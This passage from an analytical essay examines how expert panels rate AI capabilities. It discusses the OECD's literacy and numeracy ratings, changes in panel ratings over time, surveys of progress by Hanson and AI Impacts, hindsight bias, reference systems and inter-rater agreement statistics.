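The experts received the items a week before the survey opened and had two weeks to complete it online. For each item, they rated current AI on the OECD's confidence scale from 0% to 100%, with space to explain the rating, and also rated how AI would do in 2026. That made 226 ratings per person. Experts could e-mail the whole group while they worked, and several did. The OECD allowed this so that anyone who knew of a relevant system could tell the others, whereas a standard Delphi survey keeps participants apart during each round.

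Ten days after the survey, the panel met online for four hours. Each expert had a handout showing their own ratings beside the group average, and the group spent most of the meeting on items they had disagreed about. Afterwards the experts could reopen the survey, but nobody revised a rating. Baret and colleagues think a second pass through so many items was impractical. All the published percentages therefore come from before the discussion, when the experts did not yet know how differently they had understood the task.

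### The literacy results

The OECD turned the ratings into a score by counting them as votes on each item. It rounded them to Yes or No, ignored "Maybe" and "Don't know", and counted an item as one AI could answer if more than half of the remaining votes were Yes. The results below come from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, and the numbers of Yes items are calculated from its percentages.

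| Difficulty | Items | Items with a majority | Majority says Yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All | 57 | 54 | 43 | 80% |

The 80% leaves out three items on which the vote was tied. If they counted as failures, the score would be 75%.

By comparison, the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* gives an expected score of 50% for the average adult, 67% for an adult at Level 3 and 86% for one at Level 4. Since about nine adults in ten are at Level 3 or below, the OECD concluded that AI could outperform a large part of the population on this test.

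The comparison probably makes AI look better than the ratings justify, because the vote counts a likely success as a certain one. Suppose AI had a 75% chance of success on each of the 43 Yes items and a 25% chance on each of the 11 No items. Its expected score would be (43 × 0.75 + 11 × 0.25)/54, or 65%, slightly below that of a Level 3 adult.

The experts' individual averages ranged from 46% to 100%. The calculation ignored every Maybe and rounded 75% up to 100%, so an expert who never answered No averaged 100% even without predicting a perfect score. With all ratings taken at face value and Maybe counted as 50%, the range was 49% to 89%.

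A fifth of all literacy ratings were "Maybe" or "Don't know". The share was 8% for the easiest items and between 20% and 23% for the rest. When the OECD excluded the 23 items with three or more uncertain answers, the overall results hardly changed, although the estimates for the harder items fell somewhat.

### How the voting rule changes the result

A simple majority can be as narrow as six votes to five, so the OECD also counted how many items had a two-thirds majority. It repeated both counts with less weight for less confident ratings, so that a rating of 75% counts as three quarters of a Yes and a rating of 25% as three quarters of a No.

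| Rule | Literacy items settled, of 57 | Numeracy items settled, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 54 | 53 |
| Simple majority, weighted | 53 | 42 |
| Simple majority, weighted, Maybe as half a Yes | 54 | 48 |
| Two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| Two-thirds majority, weighted | 30 | 3 |
| Two-thirds majority, weighted, Maybe as half a Yes | 42 | 8 |

Under this rule, an expert's caution has much the same effect as dissent, so the drop in literacy from 48 items to 30 doesn't mean that the experts disagreed about 18 more items. If nine of the 11 experts choose 75% and the other two choose 0%, then 82% of the experts think AI can probably answer the item. But their votes add up to only 6.75, which is 61% of 11, so the item counts as unsettled.

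A stricter rule can also change the score by removing items. At Level 4 and above, requiring a two-thirds majority raised AI's score from 70% (seven of ten items) to 86% (six of seven) by removing one Yes item and two No items. The score rose because the experts had agreed less about AI's failures than about its successes, not because they had become more optimistic about hard texts. With so few items, removing three made a large difference.

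The OECD describes the consensus on literacy as high, because on average 78% of the experts who took a side on an item were in the majority. But about a fifth of the panel took no side, so the majority was usually only about seven of the 11 experts. Agreement was also more common on the easier items, with the panel reaching a two-thirds majority on 21 of the 22 items at Level 2 or below but on only seven of the 12 hardest.

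### Two camps in numeracy

In numeracy, the panel's majority votes gave AI a score of 66%. Giving less weight to less confident ratings raised the score to 67%, and also counting Maybe as half a Yes raised it to 73%. These figures include the ratings of four specialists whom the OECD added in September 2022, after the original 11 disagreed badly.

The three scores were close, but the experts disagreed widely. Of the 15 experts, five had averages between 0% and 20%, and four had averages between 80% and 100%. The OECD reports a standard deviation of 35 percentage points between the averages of the first 11 experts. The standard deviation would have been about 50 if half of them had answered 0% throughout and the other half 100%. In the literacy and science studies, it was between 14.5 and 17.3.

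About 13 of the 15 experts took a side on whether AI could answer a typical item, and on average 62% of them were in the majority. If 13 people had tossed coins, the average majority would have been 61%. The experts weren't guessing, since many of them answered the same way on almost every item. But those who nearly always said yes and those who nearly always said no largely cancelled each other out, so the few experts in between decided most items. The OECD acknowledges that a single vote often determined whether AI was rated as able to answer an item, and that the results may therefore be arbitrary.

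Yet the experts sounded more certain about numeracy than about literacy. Only 12% of their numeracy ratings were "Maybe" or "Don't know", compared with 20% of their literacy ratings. An organiser who looked only at expressed uncertainty would have wrongly judged the numeracy ratings more reliable.

The experts also rated AI lower on the easiest items than on those at Level 2. By simple majority, they judged that AI could answer 67% of the items at Level 1 and below, 75% at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% above that. People do best on the easiest items, but some of those are easy only because people see well. The OECD's example is an item that asks how many bottles are in a picture. Experts gave AI their lowest rating on it because packaging hid many of the bottles. Counting is trivial for a computer, so the low rating reflected a weakness in vision more than in numeracy.

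### The bar chart that divided the panel

The experts' discussion of particular items shows the reasons for the split. One Level 2 literacy item had a short newspaper article on a financial topic and two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a different financial indicator. Test-takers had to name two countries whose values on one indicator fell within a given range. A person can ignore the article, but has to find the right chart, pick out the bars of the right length and read off the countries.

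Both sides agreed that reading charts was still hard for AI. The optimists argued that, with enough similar charts, developers could train a system for this item within the year and the USD 1 million that the instructions allowed. The pessimists replied that no general system could both answer arithmetic questions in ordinary language and handle graphs, images and other formats. They thought building one would take technical breakthroughs well beyond that budget.

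These arguments are compatible, because a system trained on many similar charts might answer this item even though no general question-answering system could. The OECD reports that the experts generally agreed that specially trained systems could solve most of the literacy items as isolated problems, and that no AI could yet handle the whole test as well as a high-performing person. The survey allowed only one rating, so each expert had to choose which kind of system to rate. The instructions asked experts to rate one system for the whole test, but not everyone followed them.

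The experts split the same way on a numeracy item, which showed a salesperson's logbook and asked how much the company owed her for her last trip. The answer is the number of miles times a rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount. One group gave high ratings because developers could train a system on similar tables. The other group accepted that this might work for the single item, but gave low ratings because they doubted that one system could solve all the items.

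Even the experts who imagined one system pictured very different designs. One optimist proposed training a separate program for each type of item, with another program to sort the items and pass each to the right one. An expert who gave middling ratings preferred to combine separate parts for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some of the pessimists imagined a single model that learned from text and images together, a technique that was still in development. The optimist's collection of programs met the requirement for one system, although the experts expected it to fail if the items changed slightly.

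Some of the disagreement was about AI itself. The more optimistic experts thought a budget of more than USD 10 million would be enough to build a system that mastered the literacy test. The pessimists thought the obstacle was the state of language technology, which more money for one project would not overcome. Stating more clearly which system to rate would have removed the larger dispute, though not this one, and left the organisers with a narrower question for the panel.

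### The four specialists

The OECD concluded from the numeracy results that the experts needed a clearer task and that the panel needed people who knew the subject. Elliott, who led the project, writes that his team reconsidered how it had presented the task because of the results, which led to the new instructions of 2022. The team also found four researchers through their publications and conferences on mathematical reasoning in AI. One was Daniel Hendrycks, whose MATH dataset had become the leading benchmark in the field.

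The specialists still disagreed, this time about the date they were rating. One gave very low ratings, another gave mostly high ones, and two were in the middle. The standard deviation of their average ratings was 24 points, down from 35 in the first round. With only four people in the second group, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

As a group, the specialists gave scores similar to those of the first 11 experts, whose ratings were 12 points higher at Level 2 and somewhat lower at the other levels. The OECD inferred that neither the new instructions nor the different expertise had much effect on the group result. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because two panels can reach similar results for different reasons and the specialist panel had only four members.

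The specialists also rated AI nine months later. In the meantime, Google had presented Minerva, a language model adapted to quantitative problems, and large laboratories were working on models that handle both text and images. The OECD nevertheless combined both sets of ratings, so its figure of 66% doesn't describe AI at any single date.

### From test items to occupational tasks

In July 2022 the OECD tried rating AI on practical work instead. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman describe the 13 tasks, which came from German vocational examinations and US tests for certifying or licensing workers. The tasks covered six occupations, including nursing, metalwork and cosmetology. Staneva and colleagues expected concrete tasks to reduce the confusion over general and narrow systems. An expert can judge whether a machine can do a manicure, for example, without considering its other abilities.

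Twelve experts rated the tasks on the confidence scale and discussed them in a three-hour meeting. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that the experts' average confidence per task ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven of the 12 gave the same answer on nine tasks, agreeing on Yes for four and No for five. Dental assistants' tasks, which involved retrieving information, scored much higher than tasks needing skilled hands or advanced reasoning. Individual experts' averages ranged from 30% to 73%, and the four robotics specialists were somewhat more optimistic than the other eight.

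The experts knew little about the occupations, which created new difficulties. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of an unspecified part, and some experts searched the internet for background on the work. Most of the tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The experts had 35% confidence that AI could do a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% confidence that it could do a chemical perm, which had a long one. Perhaps a short description makes a job sound easy by leaving out the difficult parts. But a perm also involves chemicals and a person's head, so it may be harder to automate, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

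Long tasks were difficult to rate even when the experts understood them, because an error in one step can spoil the next. A robot that completes each of ten steps 95% of the time would finish all ten without an error only about 60% of the time. The setting also mattered, since a robot may weld reliably in a factory arranged around it but fail in a private home. The experts still had to decide whether to imagine a general-purpose system or one built for the task, which brought back the confusion that concrete tasks were supposed to reduce.

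The experts liked having each task broken down into steps because they could then say which parts AI could do. In September the OECD extended this approach by asking about the abilities that nine of the tasks require, such as dexterity or logical reasoning. The experts rated AI's level and the level a human worker would need, using 18 categories from the consulting firm McKinsey, each with three levels.

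This worked poorly. Some experts didn't know whether to rate AI's dexterity in general or in the task at hand, and many answered "Don't know". The categories also overlapped. The example for basic language generation was web search results, which belonged under information retrieval. Kalamova concludes that complex tasks are hard to rate because experts have to judge every ability involved and then how well AI can combine them. The project began looking for scales that illustrate each level with a concrete task.

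### What the ratings established about AI in 2021

The study's firmest result is that language technology in 2021 could probably handle the easier literacy items if developers trained it on similar ones. Nobody ran a system on the test, so the study did not establish that any existing system could take it. The estimates for harder texts are less certain because there was less agreement and there were fewer items. In numeracy, the panel reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of 56 items, including two of the nine easiest, so its 66% score should not be used as a measurement. The panel's discussion was more informative than the score, because both camps seemed to accept that a set of narrow programs could solve the test and that AI still lacked general mathematical ability.

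The experts' agreement on literacy may also be less independent than it looks, because some of it could come from having seen the same benchmark results. They found literacy easier to rate because the items resembled existing applications and benchmarks, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers questions about a passage of text. The panel split on numeracy, where the items were less like anything researchers had tested. Expert judgement is supposed to be most useful for items of this kind.

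The OECD also used the literacy result to estimate effects on employment, concluding that AI could affect the literacy-related tasks of the 59% of workers who use literacy daily and are at Level 3 or below. This goes beyond what the panel had agreed on. The experts generally agreed that systems trained on similar items could solve most of the test, but also that these systems would be limited to PIAAC and have no practical use. The OECD warned that a good score would not show that AI could read as flexibly as an adult in everyday life, but its workforce estimate assumes that AI can do much of that reading.

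## Rating past systems and measuring change

To measure progress, a researcher needs ratings of AI as it stood on at least two dates. In a repeated design, one panel rates the systems available at the time and a later panel rates newer ones. In a retrospective design, today's experts rate both old and new systems, or estimate how much a field has progressed. Repeated ratings mislead when the later panel is stricter or understands the question differently. Retrospective ratings can avoid this problem by using a single panel, but they depend on what experts remember about old systems and what they have learned since.

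### The OECD's panels of 2016 and 2021

The OECD had experts rate AI on its literacy and numeracy test in 2016 and again in 2021. The original report on the 2016 pilot averaged the experts' ratings, so the OECD recalculated those results with the majority vote it used in 2021. The table shows the share of questions that a majority of experts thought AI could answer, as reported in *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. The full panel's numeracy figures for 2016 are calculated from the declines given in that report.

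| | All experts, 2016 | All experts, 2021 | Six experts on both panels, 2016 | Same six, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
| Literacy, Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 33% | 76% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 22% | 78% |
| Literacy, whole test | 55% | 80% | 48% | 85% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | about 82% | 63% | 54% | 93% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | about 75% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
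| Numeracy, whole test | about 80% | 66% | not given | not given |

Rated literacy rose by 25 points, with the largest rise on the hardest texts. The OECD attributes the rise to language models trained on very large amounts of text, such as BERT. These models appeared from 2018 and raised scores on many benchmarks. This explanation is plausible, although the experts knew those scores when they gave their ratings.

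Among the six experts who served on both panels, the rise was 37 points, so changing the other members seems to have hidden part of the rise. The five who left had given middling to high literacy ratings in 2016. Of their five replacements, two gave the lowest ratings on the new panel, two gave the highest, and one gave a middling rating.

The statistical evidence for the rise is weaker than the OECD suggests. The OECD calls the increase in the experts' average literacy ratings significant at p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise this large about 8% of the time. Researchers usually require 5% or less. The figure is also consistent with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.15. For the six experts, the OECD reports p = 0.05, which would become about 0.10 in a two-sided test, and with so few people even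 a large change is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Why rated numeracy fell

AI's arithmetic rating fell between 2016 and 2021, by 14 points on the whole test and by 35 on the hardest items, although nobody thinks AI got worse at arithmetic in that time. The six experts' individual averages partly explain the drop.

| Expert | Numeracy rating, 2016 | Numeracy rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
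| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Average | 58% | 67% |

Rus explained that in 2021 he had assumed a more general system than in 2016. He was also the only one of the six to lower his literacy rating, for the same reason. The other five experts' average rose from 56% to 80%, so his new interpretation of the question reduced the group's gain by about 15 points. Keeping the same people on a panel prevents differences between people from looking like progress, but they may still interpret the question differently the second time.

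The majority vote made the results even less stable. On the hardest numeracy items, the full 2016 panel rated AI at about 75%, while the six experts rated it at 20%. When the OECD averaged the ratings instead, so that a single vote could no longer decide an item, AI's numeracy rating still fell, but by less on the harder items.

The change of answer scale may also have affected the comparison. An expert leaning towards Yes might have chosen Maybe in 2016, which the comparison leaves out, but could choose 75% in 2021, which counts as Yes. If three experts say Yes, four say No and four lean towards Yes, the vote on the 2016 scale could be three to four, and AI fails the item. On the 2021 scale it is seven to four, and AI passes, although nobody has changed their mind. The new scale probably had little effect on the literacy results, where about 40% of items had three or more uncertain answers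 in both years. In numeracy that share fell from around half to 18%, so the two sets of votes are harder to compare.

Changing the panel can make a comparison misleading, as one OECD forecast shows. In 2016 the OECD asked only Davis, Forbus and Graesser, who were already the most sceptical about AI's numeracy, what AI would be able to do in 2026. By majority, they expected it to answer 40% of the hardest numeracy items. Comparing this with the full panel's 75% for 2016 would wrongly suggest that experts expected AI to decline.

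### Hanson's question about the past twenty years

Asking one group about progress over a whole period avoids the need to compare different panels. Hanson began doing this in 2012 (*AI Progress Estimate*), after a conference on probability in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. He guessed that the field had come 5–10% of the way to human ability in those twenty years. Over the next five years, he asked other experts how far their own subfields had come. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collects the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

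| Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI (Hanson and a few colleagues) | 5–10% | None |
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell) | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan) | 10% | None |
| Computer-assisted training (Wendy Hall) | Under 1% | Not given |
| Natural language processing (Claire Cardie) | 20% | Not given |
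| Language (Henry Kautz) | 10% | Faster |
| Constraint satisfaction (Boi Faltings, Henry Kautz) | At or past human level at the start | Not given |
| Constraint reasoning (Francesca Rossi) | 10% | Slower |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | Under 1% | Faster |
| Robotics (Jeff Legault) | 5% | Faster |
| Early human vision (Timothy Meese) | 5% | Slower |
| Big data analysis (David Kelley) | 5% | Faster |
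| Explanations people can understand (Thore Husfeldt) | Under 0.5% | Not given |
| No particular subfield (Margaret Boden) | 5% | Not given |

Hanson wanted each expert to judge the field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, which keeps the disappointing parts of the field in the assessment. In hindsight, one can always define an area in which AI has done well. Someone who asks today about progress in generating images, for example, has probably picked that topic because it succeeded.

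Hanson concluded from the 5–10% estimates that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps many centuries. Dividing twenty years by the share of the distance covered in that time gives the total time needed. If a field has come 5% of the way, the total is 400 years and 380 remain. At 10%, 180 years remain, and at 20%, 80 remain.

Hanson mostly asked people he met at conferences and private events. A report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving lists his survey among those that didn't choose participants by objective criteria. Even a better sample would have had the usual problem with percentage questions, since each expert had to remember the starting point and decide what counts as human level.

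This may explain the answers on constraints, which concern problems such as drawing up a timetable without clashes. Faltings and Kautz thought that programs had reached human level twenty years earlier, while Rossi thought the field had covered only 10% of the distance over those twenty years. Faltings and Kautz may have been thinking of solving a timetable whose rules are already written down, and Rossi may have been including the work of finding out what the rules should be. Peter Norvig, another AI researcher, gave no percentage but said that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, which is arguably more informative.

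The distance to human ability can also seem to grow as a field advances. Second Thoughts argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* that researchers see the full size of some problems only after solving parts of them. Suppose experts think a field has covered 20 units of 100, so they answer 20%. Later the field has covered twice as much, but experts now think the total is 400 units, so their answer falls to 10%. Hanson's wording doesn't prevent this, because it fixes what belongs to the field but not how far away experts think human ability is.

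His extrapolation also assumes that the pace stays the same. Four of the experts saw acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown, while the others gave no view. (The summary on the AI Impacts page still mentions only one who saw acceleration, because most of the others answered after it was published.) If a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years and its pace then doubles every twenty years, it covers 10, 20 and 40% in the next three periods and the remaining 25% in about six years. It would then arrive 66 years after the expert's answer, compared with 380 years at a constant pace.

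The assumption of a steady pace already looks wrong for language. Cardie's and Kautz's answers imply progress of 2.5 to 5 points every five years, whereas the six OECD experts raised AI's literacy rating by 37 points between 2016 and 2021. The scales differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

### Past progress in surveys of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey, with 352 respondents who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Some of them got a version of Hanson's question, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives in full. The question defines three levels: where the respondent's research area was when they started working in it, where it is now, and where AI would have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies. The respondent then estimates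 how much of the distance from the first level to the third the area has covered.

Each person's period begins when they entered the area, so they had at least seen the starting point themselves. But this makes answers from people with different careers hard to compare. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers to human-level AI (HLAI), counting from 2020, and gives a median of 372 years for Hanson's experts and 36 years for the 2016 survey.

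Experience accounts for at least part of the difference. Among the 2016 respondents, the median was 24 years for the 69 people with less than ten years' experience in their area and 86 years for the 38 with ten or more. Of those 38, the eight with at least twenty years' experience had a median of 142 years.

Newcomers may overestimate what they have seen, but the same pattern could arise even if everyone answers accurately. Imagine a field that covers 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher with twenty years' experience has seen 15% of the distance covered, which at that average rate implies 113 more years. Someone who joined five years ago has seen progress of 10 of the 95 points that remained, or 10.5%, which implies about 43 more years. They agree about the years they have both seen, and their estimates differ only because they average over different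 periods.

AI Impacts also excluded answers of 100% or more because it wanted to estimate the remaining distance. This removed only four of the 111 answers in the 2016 data. The exclusion makes sense for a forecast, but a measure of past progress should keep these answers so that it includes the fields that have succeeded.

The survey also asked respondents which half of their time in the area had seen faster progress. Grace and colleagues report that 67% chose the second half and 10% the first, though a table in the same paper gives 65% and 11%. The median career was only six years, so a typical respondent was comparing two consecutive three-year periods. The answers don't show how much faster progress had become, and recent advances may be easier to remember.

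Grace's team repeated the question in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that most respondents again said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The median time in the area was by then five years. The two results don't establish that progress accelerated throughout the period between the surveys, because most respondents in each had seen only a few years of progress.

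Survey respondents also judged what had caused the past decade's progress. In 2016 the median respondent thought there would have been 30% less progress with half the research effort, and 50% less if computing costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. In 2022 the medians were 25% and 60%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Experts get no feedback on such judgements because nobody can rerun the decade with fewer researchers. In 2023 unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, and the survey team suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

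Repeated surveys of this kind have the same comparison problem as the OECD's panels. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again in 2019 but could match only 49 people's answers across the two surveys (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022). Those respondents' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant in so small a group. The researchers also reworded many questions, and AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own surveys.

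A panel can change even when the recruitment rule stays the same. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports on the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. The survey team thinks it probably underrepresents people at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it recruits. If these people rate systems differently from other researchers, the average rating can change even when neither AI nor anyone's opinion has changed.

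### Hindsight bias and archived outputs

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them the outcome. Those people judged that outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They were mostly unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their answers.

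An expert who rates the AI of 2016 today knows that language models improved enormously soon afterwards, so the techniques of 2016 may seem closer to success than they did at the time. If the old systems deserve 40 and the current ones 80, but hindsight raises the old rating to 55, the measured gain is 25 points instead of 40. Comparison with current systems may have the opposite effect and make an old system look worse than it was. An organiser can't correct for these errors by subtracting a fixed amount, because their size and net direction are unknown.

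It is better to give the experts the old system's actual output, as the model interview guide does with its saved translations from 2020. The organiser should remove the names and dates and shuffle the old and new versions together. The translators then don't have to rely on memory, and they judge every text on the same day by the same standard.

Raters may still guess the dates of texts when the dates are left out. An old system may have a recognisable style, as some models did in the GDPval study. The organiser can ask raters afterwards which texts they thought were old, but correct guesses don't prove there is a problem, because newer translations are usually better and a rater can guess from quality alone. Comparing pairs of texts that got the same rating is more useful. If raters can still tell which text is older, they are recognising it by something other than quality.

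Companies tend to publish their best examples, so an old demonstration may make a system look better than it was. The organiser therefore needs saved output from a fixed set of tasks, including the failures. A current system may also have been trained on published translations of the old passages, which would exaggerate its progress. If the old system still runs, the organiser can avoid this by giving both systems new passages. Otherwise, the organiser can compare them only on tasks whose output was saved at the time.

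Experts who are used to current systems may also give every old one a very low rating. In the study of experts' judgements of novices, the experts distinguished poorly between weak performers, which suggests this risk. A panel might then measure the gain from 2020 to today reasonably well but miss most of the improvement between 2016 and 2020. Having the panel choose the better output from each of several pairs of old outputs would probably show that improvement better than a rating scale.

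The OECD's experts rated hypothetical systems that had never taken the test, so there were no archived outputs to use in its comparison. The OECD could only have asked the 2021 panel to rate 2016 techniques from memory.

### Reference systems

Even a rating from memory would have helped to interpret Rus's answers. If he had rated the AI of 2016 again by his new standard, he would probably have put it at 2% or lower, and the apparent fall of 68 points would have disappeared. A reference system is one that every later panel rates again. Including one adds a small retrospective rating to a repeated design and lets the organiser estimate how much stricter or more lenient each new panel is.

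Suppose two panels rate translation systems from 0 to 100.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 40 | 30 |
| Newest system at the time | 60 | 65 |
| Lead of the newest system over the reference | 20 | 35 |

The raw gain is 65 − 60 = 5 points. But panel 2 gave the reference system 10 points less than panel 1 did, although the system hadn't changed. If panel 2 is 10 points stricter on every system, panel 1 would have given the latest system 75, and the adjusted gain is 15 points. Subtracting the earlier lead over the reference system from the latest one gives the same result, 35 − 20 = 15.

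This adjustment assumes that the difference in severity is constant across the scale, and one reference system isn't enough to test that. Panel 2 may instead rate every system a quarter lower than panel 1 would, which would also turn 40 into 30. Panel 1 would then have rated the latest system at 65/0.75, or about 87, for a gain of 27 points. Or panel 2 may be stricter only with weak systems, in which case the raw gain of 5 points is correct.

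The organiser can find out by also having panel 2 rate the system that panel 1 gave 60.

| How panel 2 differs | Its rating of panel 1's newest system | Gain on panel 1's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower for every system | 50 | 15 |
| A quarter lower for every system | 45 | about 27 |
| Lower only for weak systems | 60 | 5 |

The adjustment also assumes that both panels read the scale the same way. Suppose panel 2 takes "translation" to include live conversation. The reference system handles only text, so it loses 10 points, while the latest system handles both and loses none. Panel 2 isn't stricter about text, but the adjustment gives the latest system 10 points it never lost. The correct gain for written translation is 5. A written definition of the task helps prevent this, as does asking each expert to describe what they rated.

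The adjustment also fails if panel 2 recognises the reference system and marks it down for being old. The organiser would then think the panel was harsh on all systems and overstate the gain, so the outputs should not include names or dates. They also have to be produced with the same version and settings, since a company may update a product without changing its name.

The correction also makes the estimated gain less precise. If each of the four average ratings has an independent error of about 3 points, the raw gain has an error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and the adjusted gain has an error of 3 × √4, or 6 points. Adjusting is therefore worthwhile only when panels differ in severity by more than a few points, which the organiser usually can't know without a reference system. Differences between members of one panel need a separate statistical correction.

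A reference system should start near the middle of the scale. If both panels rate it close to zero, the ratings show almost nothing about which panel is stricter, because a strict panel can't go much lower. As systems improve and the old reference falls towards the bottom of the scale, the organiser should add a newer one and have at least one panel rate both. The outputs of today's best system are the obvious candidate, and they are easiest to save while the system is still running.

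## Combining ratings and measuring agreement

A reference system can show that one panel is stricter than another. Within a single panel, the organiser must still measure how much the experts agree, then either combine their ratings into one result or report more than one.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Plain percentage agreement can be high by chance, because two experts who say yes to nearly everything will usually match. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

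κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the experts would agree if each gave as many Yes and No answers as before but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two pairs of experts each judge whether a system can answer 50 items.

| | First pair | Second pair |
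|---|---|---|
| Both say Yes | 38 | 20 |
| Both say No | 2 | 20 |
| Only one expert says Yes | 10 (5 each) | 10 (5 each) |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Each expert's share of Yes answers | 86% | 50% |
| Chance agreement | 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.60 |

This can seem unfair to the first pair, who may simply have been rating an easy test, but an organiser learns less from them about where the system fails. At least one of them said No to 12 items, and they agreed on only two of those. In the second pair, at least one expert said No to 30 items, and they agreed on 20. It helps to publish agreement on Yes and No separately. The experts in the first pair gave 86 Yes answers between them, of which 76 (88%) matched the other expert's answer, but only four of their 14 No answers (29%) did. In the second pair, both figures are 80%.

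Baret and colleagues report that kappa was generally low in the OECD's studies but give no values. It can be estimated roughly from the size of the majorities. On a typical literacy item in 2021, about seven of the nine experts who took a side were in the majority. That means 22 of the 36 possible pairs of experts agreed, or 61%. About two thirds of the answers would have been Yes, so chance would produce 55% agreement, and kappa is about 0.13. On a typical numeracy item the split was about eight to five, so 38 of the 78 pairs agreed, or 49%. Chance would produce 50%, so kappa is about zero.

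The literacy estimate is probably too low, because it treats every item as typical when the experts were nearly unanimous on some of the easy ones. The literacy kappa is low partly because the experts said Yes so often, as in the first pair above. That can't explain the numeracy figure, since Yes and No answers were almost evenly balanced for numeracy.

Experts can also have a low kappa while agreeing about which items are harder. Suppose one expert says Yes to 45 of 50 items and another says Yes to only five of those 45. They agree on ten items, and kappa is 0.02. They may still rank the items identically and differ only in how sure of success they have to be before they say Yes. Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures agreement about order. Murray and colleagues used it to compare a language model's ranking of tasks by difficulty with experts' rankings, and found them close.

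### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

In its basic form, kappa compares two experts and treats every mismatch as equally bad. On the OECD's confidence scale, an expert who chooses 75% and one who chooses 100% nearly agree, but kappa counts them as disagreeing just as much as experts who choose 0% and 100%. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the difference into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

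For numerical ratings, alpha measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Suppose one expert rates four items 100, 75, 25 and 0, and another rates them 75, 100, 0 and 25. They never give the same rating, so plain agreement is 0% and kappa is −0.33. But every difference is 25 points, so the observed disagreement is 25², or 625. The average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from all eight is 3,571. Alpha is therefore 1 − 625/3,571, or about 0.83, which fits the impression that both experts expect success on the same two items.

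Alpha also works with any number of experts and with missing ratings, so an organiser can leave out "Don't know" answers without discarding the whole item. But the analyst has to choose how to measure disagreement, and squared differences make sense only if a step from 0% to 25% means about as much as a step from 75% to 100%.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical ratings of several systems. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the systems, and it has two common versions. Suppose one expert rates five systems 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a stricter colleague rates each of them 10 points lower. The consistency version ignores this constant gap and gives 1, while the absolute agreement version counts it and gives 0.83. Consistency is enough for ranking the systems, but reporting how good they are requires absolute agreement.

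Both versions depend on which systems the panel rates. If the five systems were spaced only two points apart, with the stricter expert still 10 points lower, absolute agreement would fall from 0.83 to 0.17, even though the experts were behaving exactly as before. A panel can therefore look reliable just because someone added a very weak old system to the list.

| Statistic | What it corrects for | Ratings it suits | Main weakness |
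|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Nothing | Scales with few categories | It is high whenever almost all answers are the same |
| Cohen's kappa | Matches expected by chance | Two experts and unordered categories | It treats a near match as a complete mismatch |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Chance, and the size of each disagreement | Categories, ranks or numbers, from any number of experts | It depends on how the analyst measures disagreement |
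| Intraclass correlation | The spread between systems and, in one version, severity | Numerical ratings of several systems | It falls when the systems are similar |

### How many experts a stable average needs

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. It gives the reliability of an average of n ratings, where r is the reliability of one expert's ratings:

Reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

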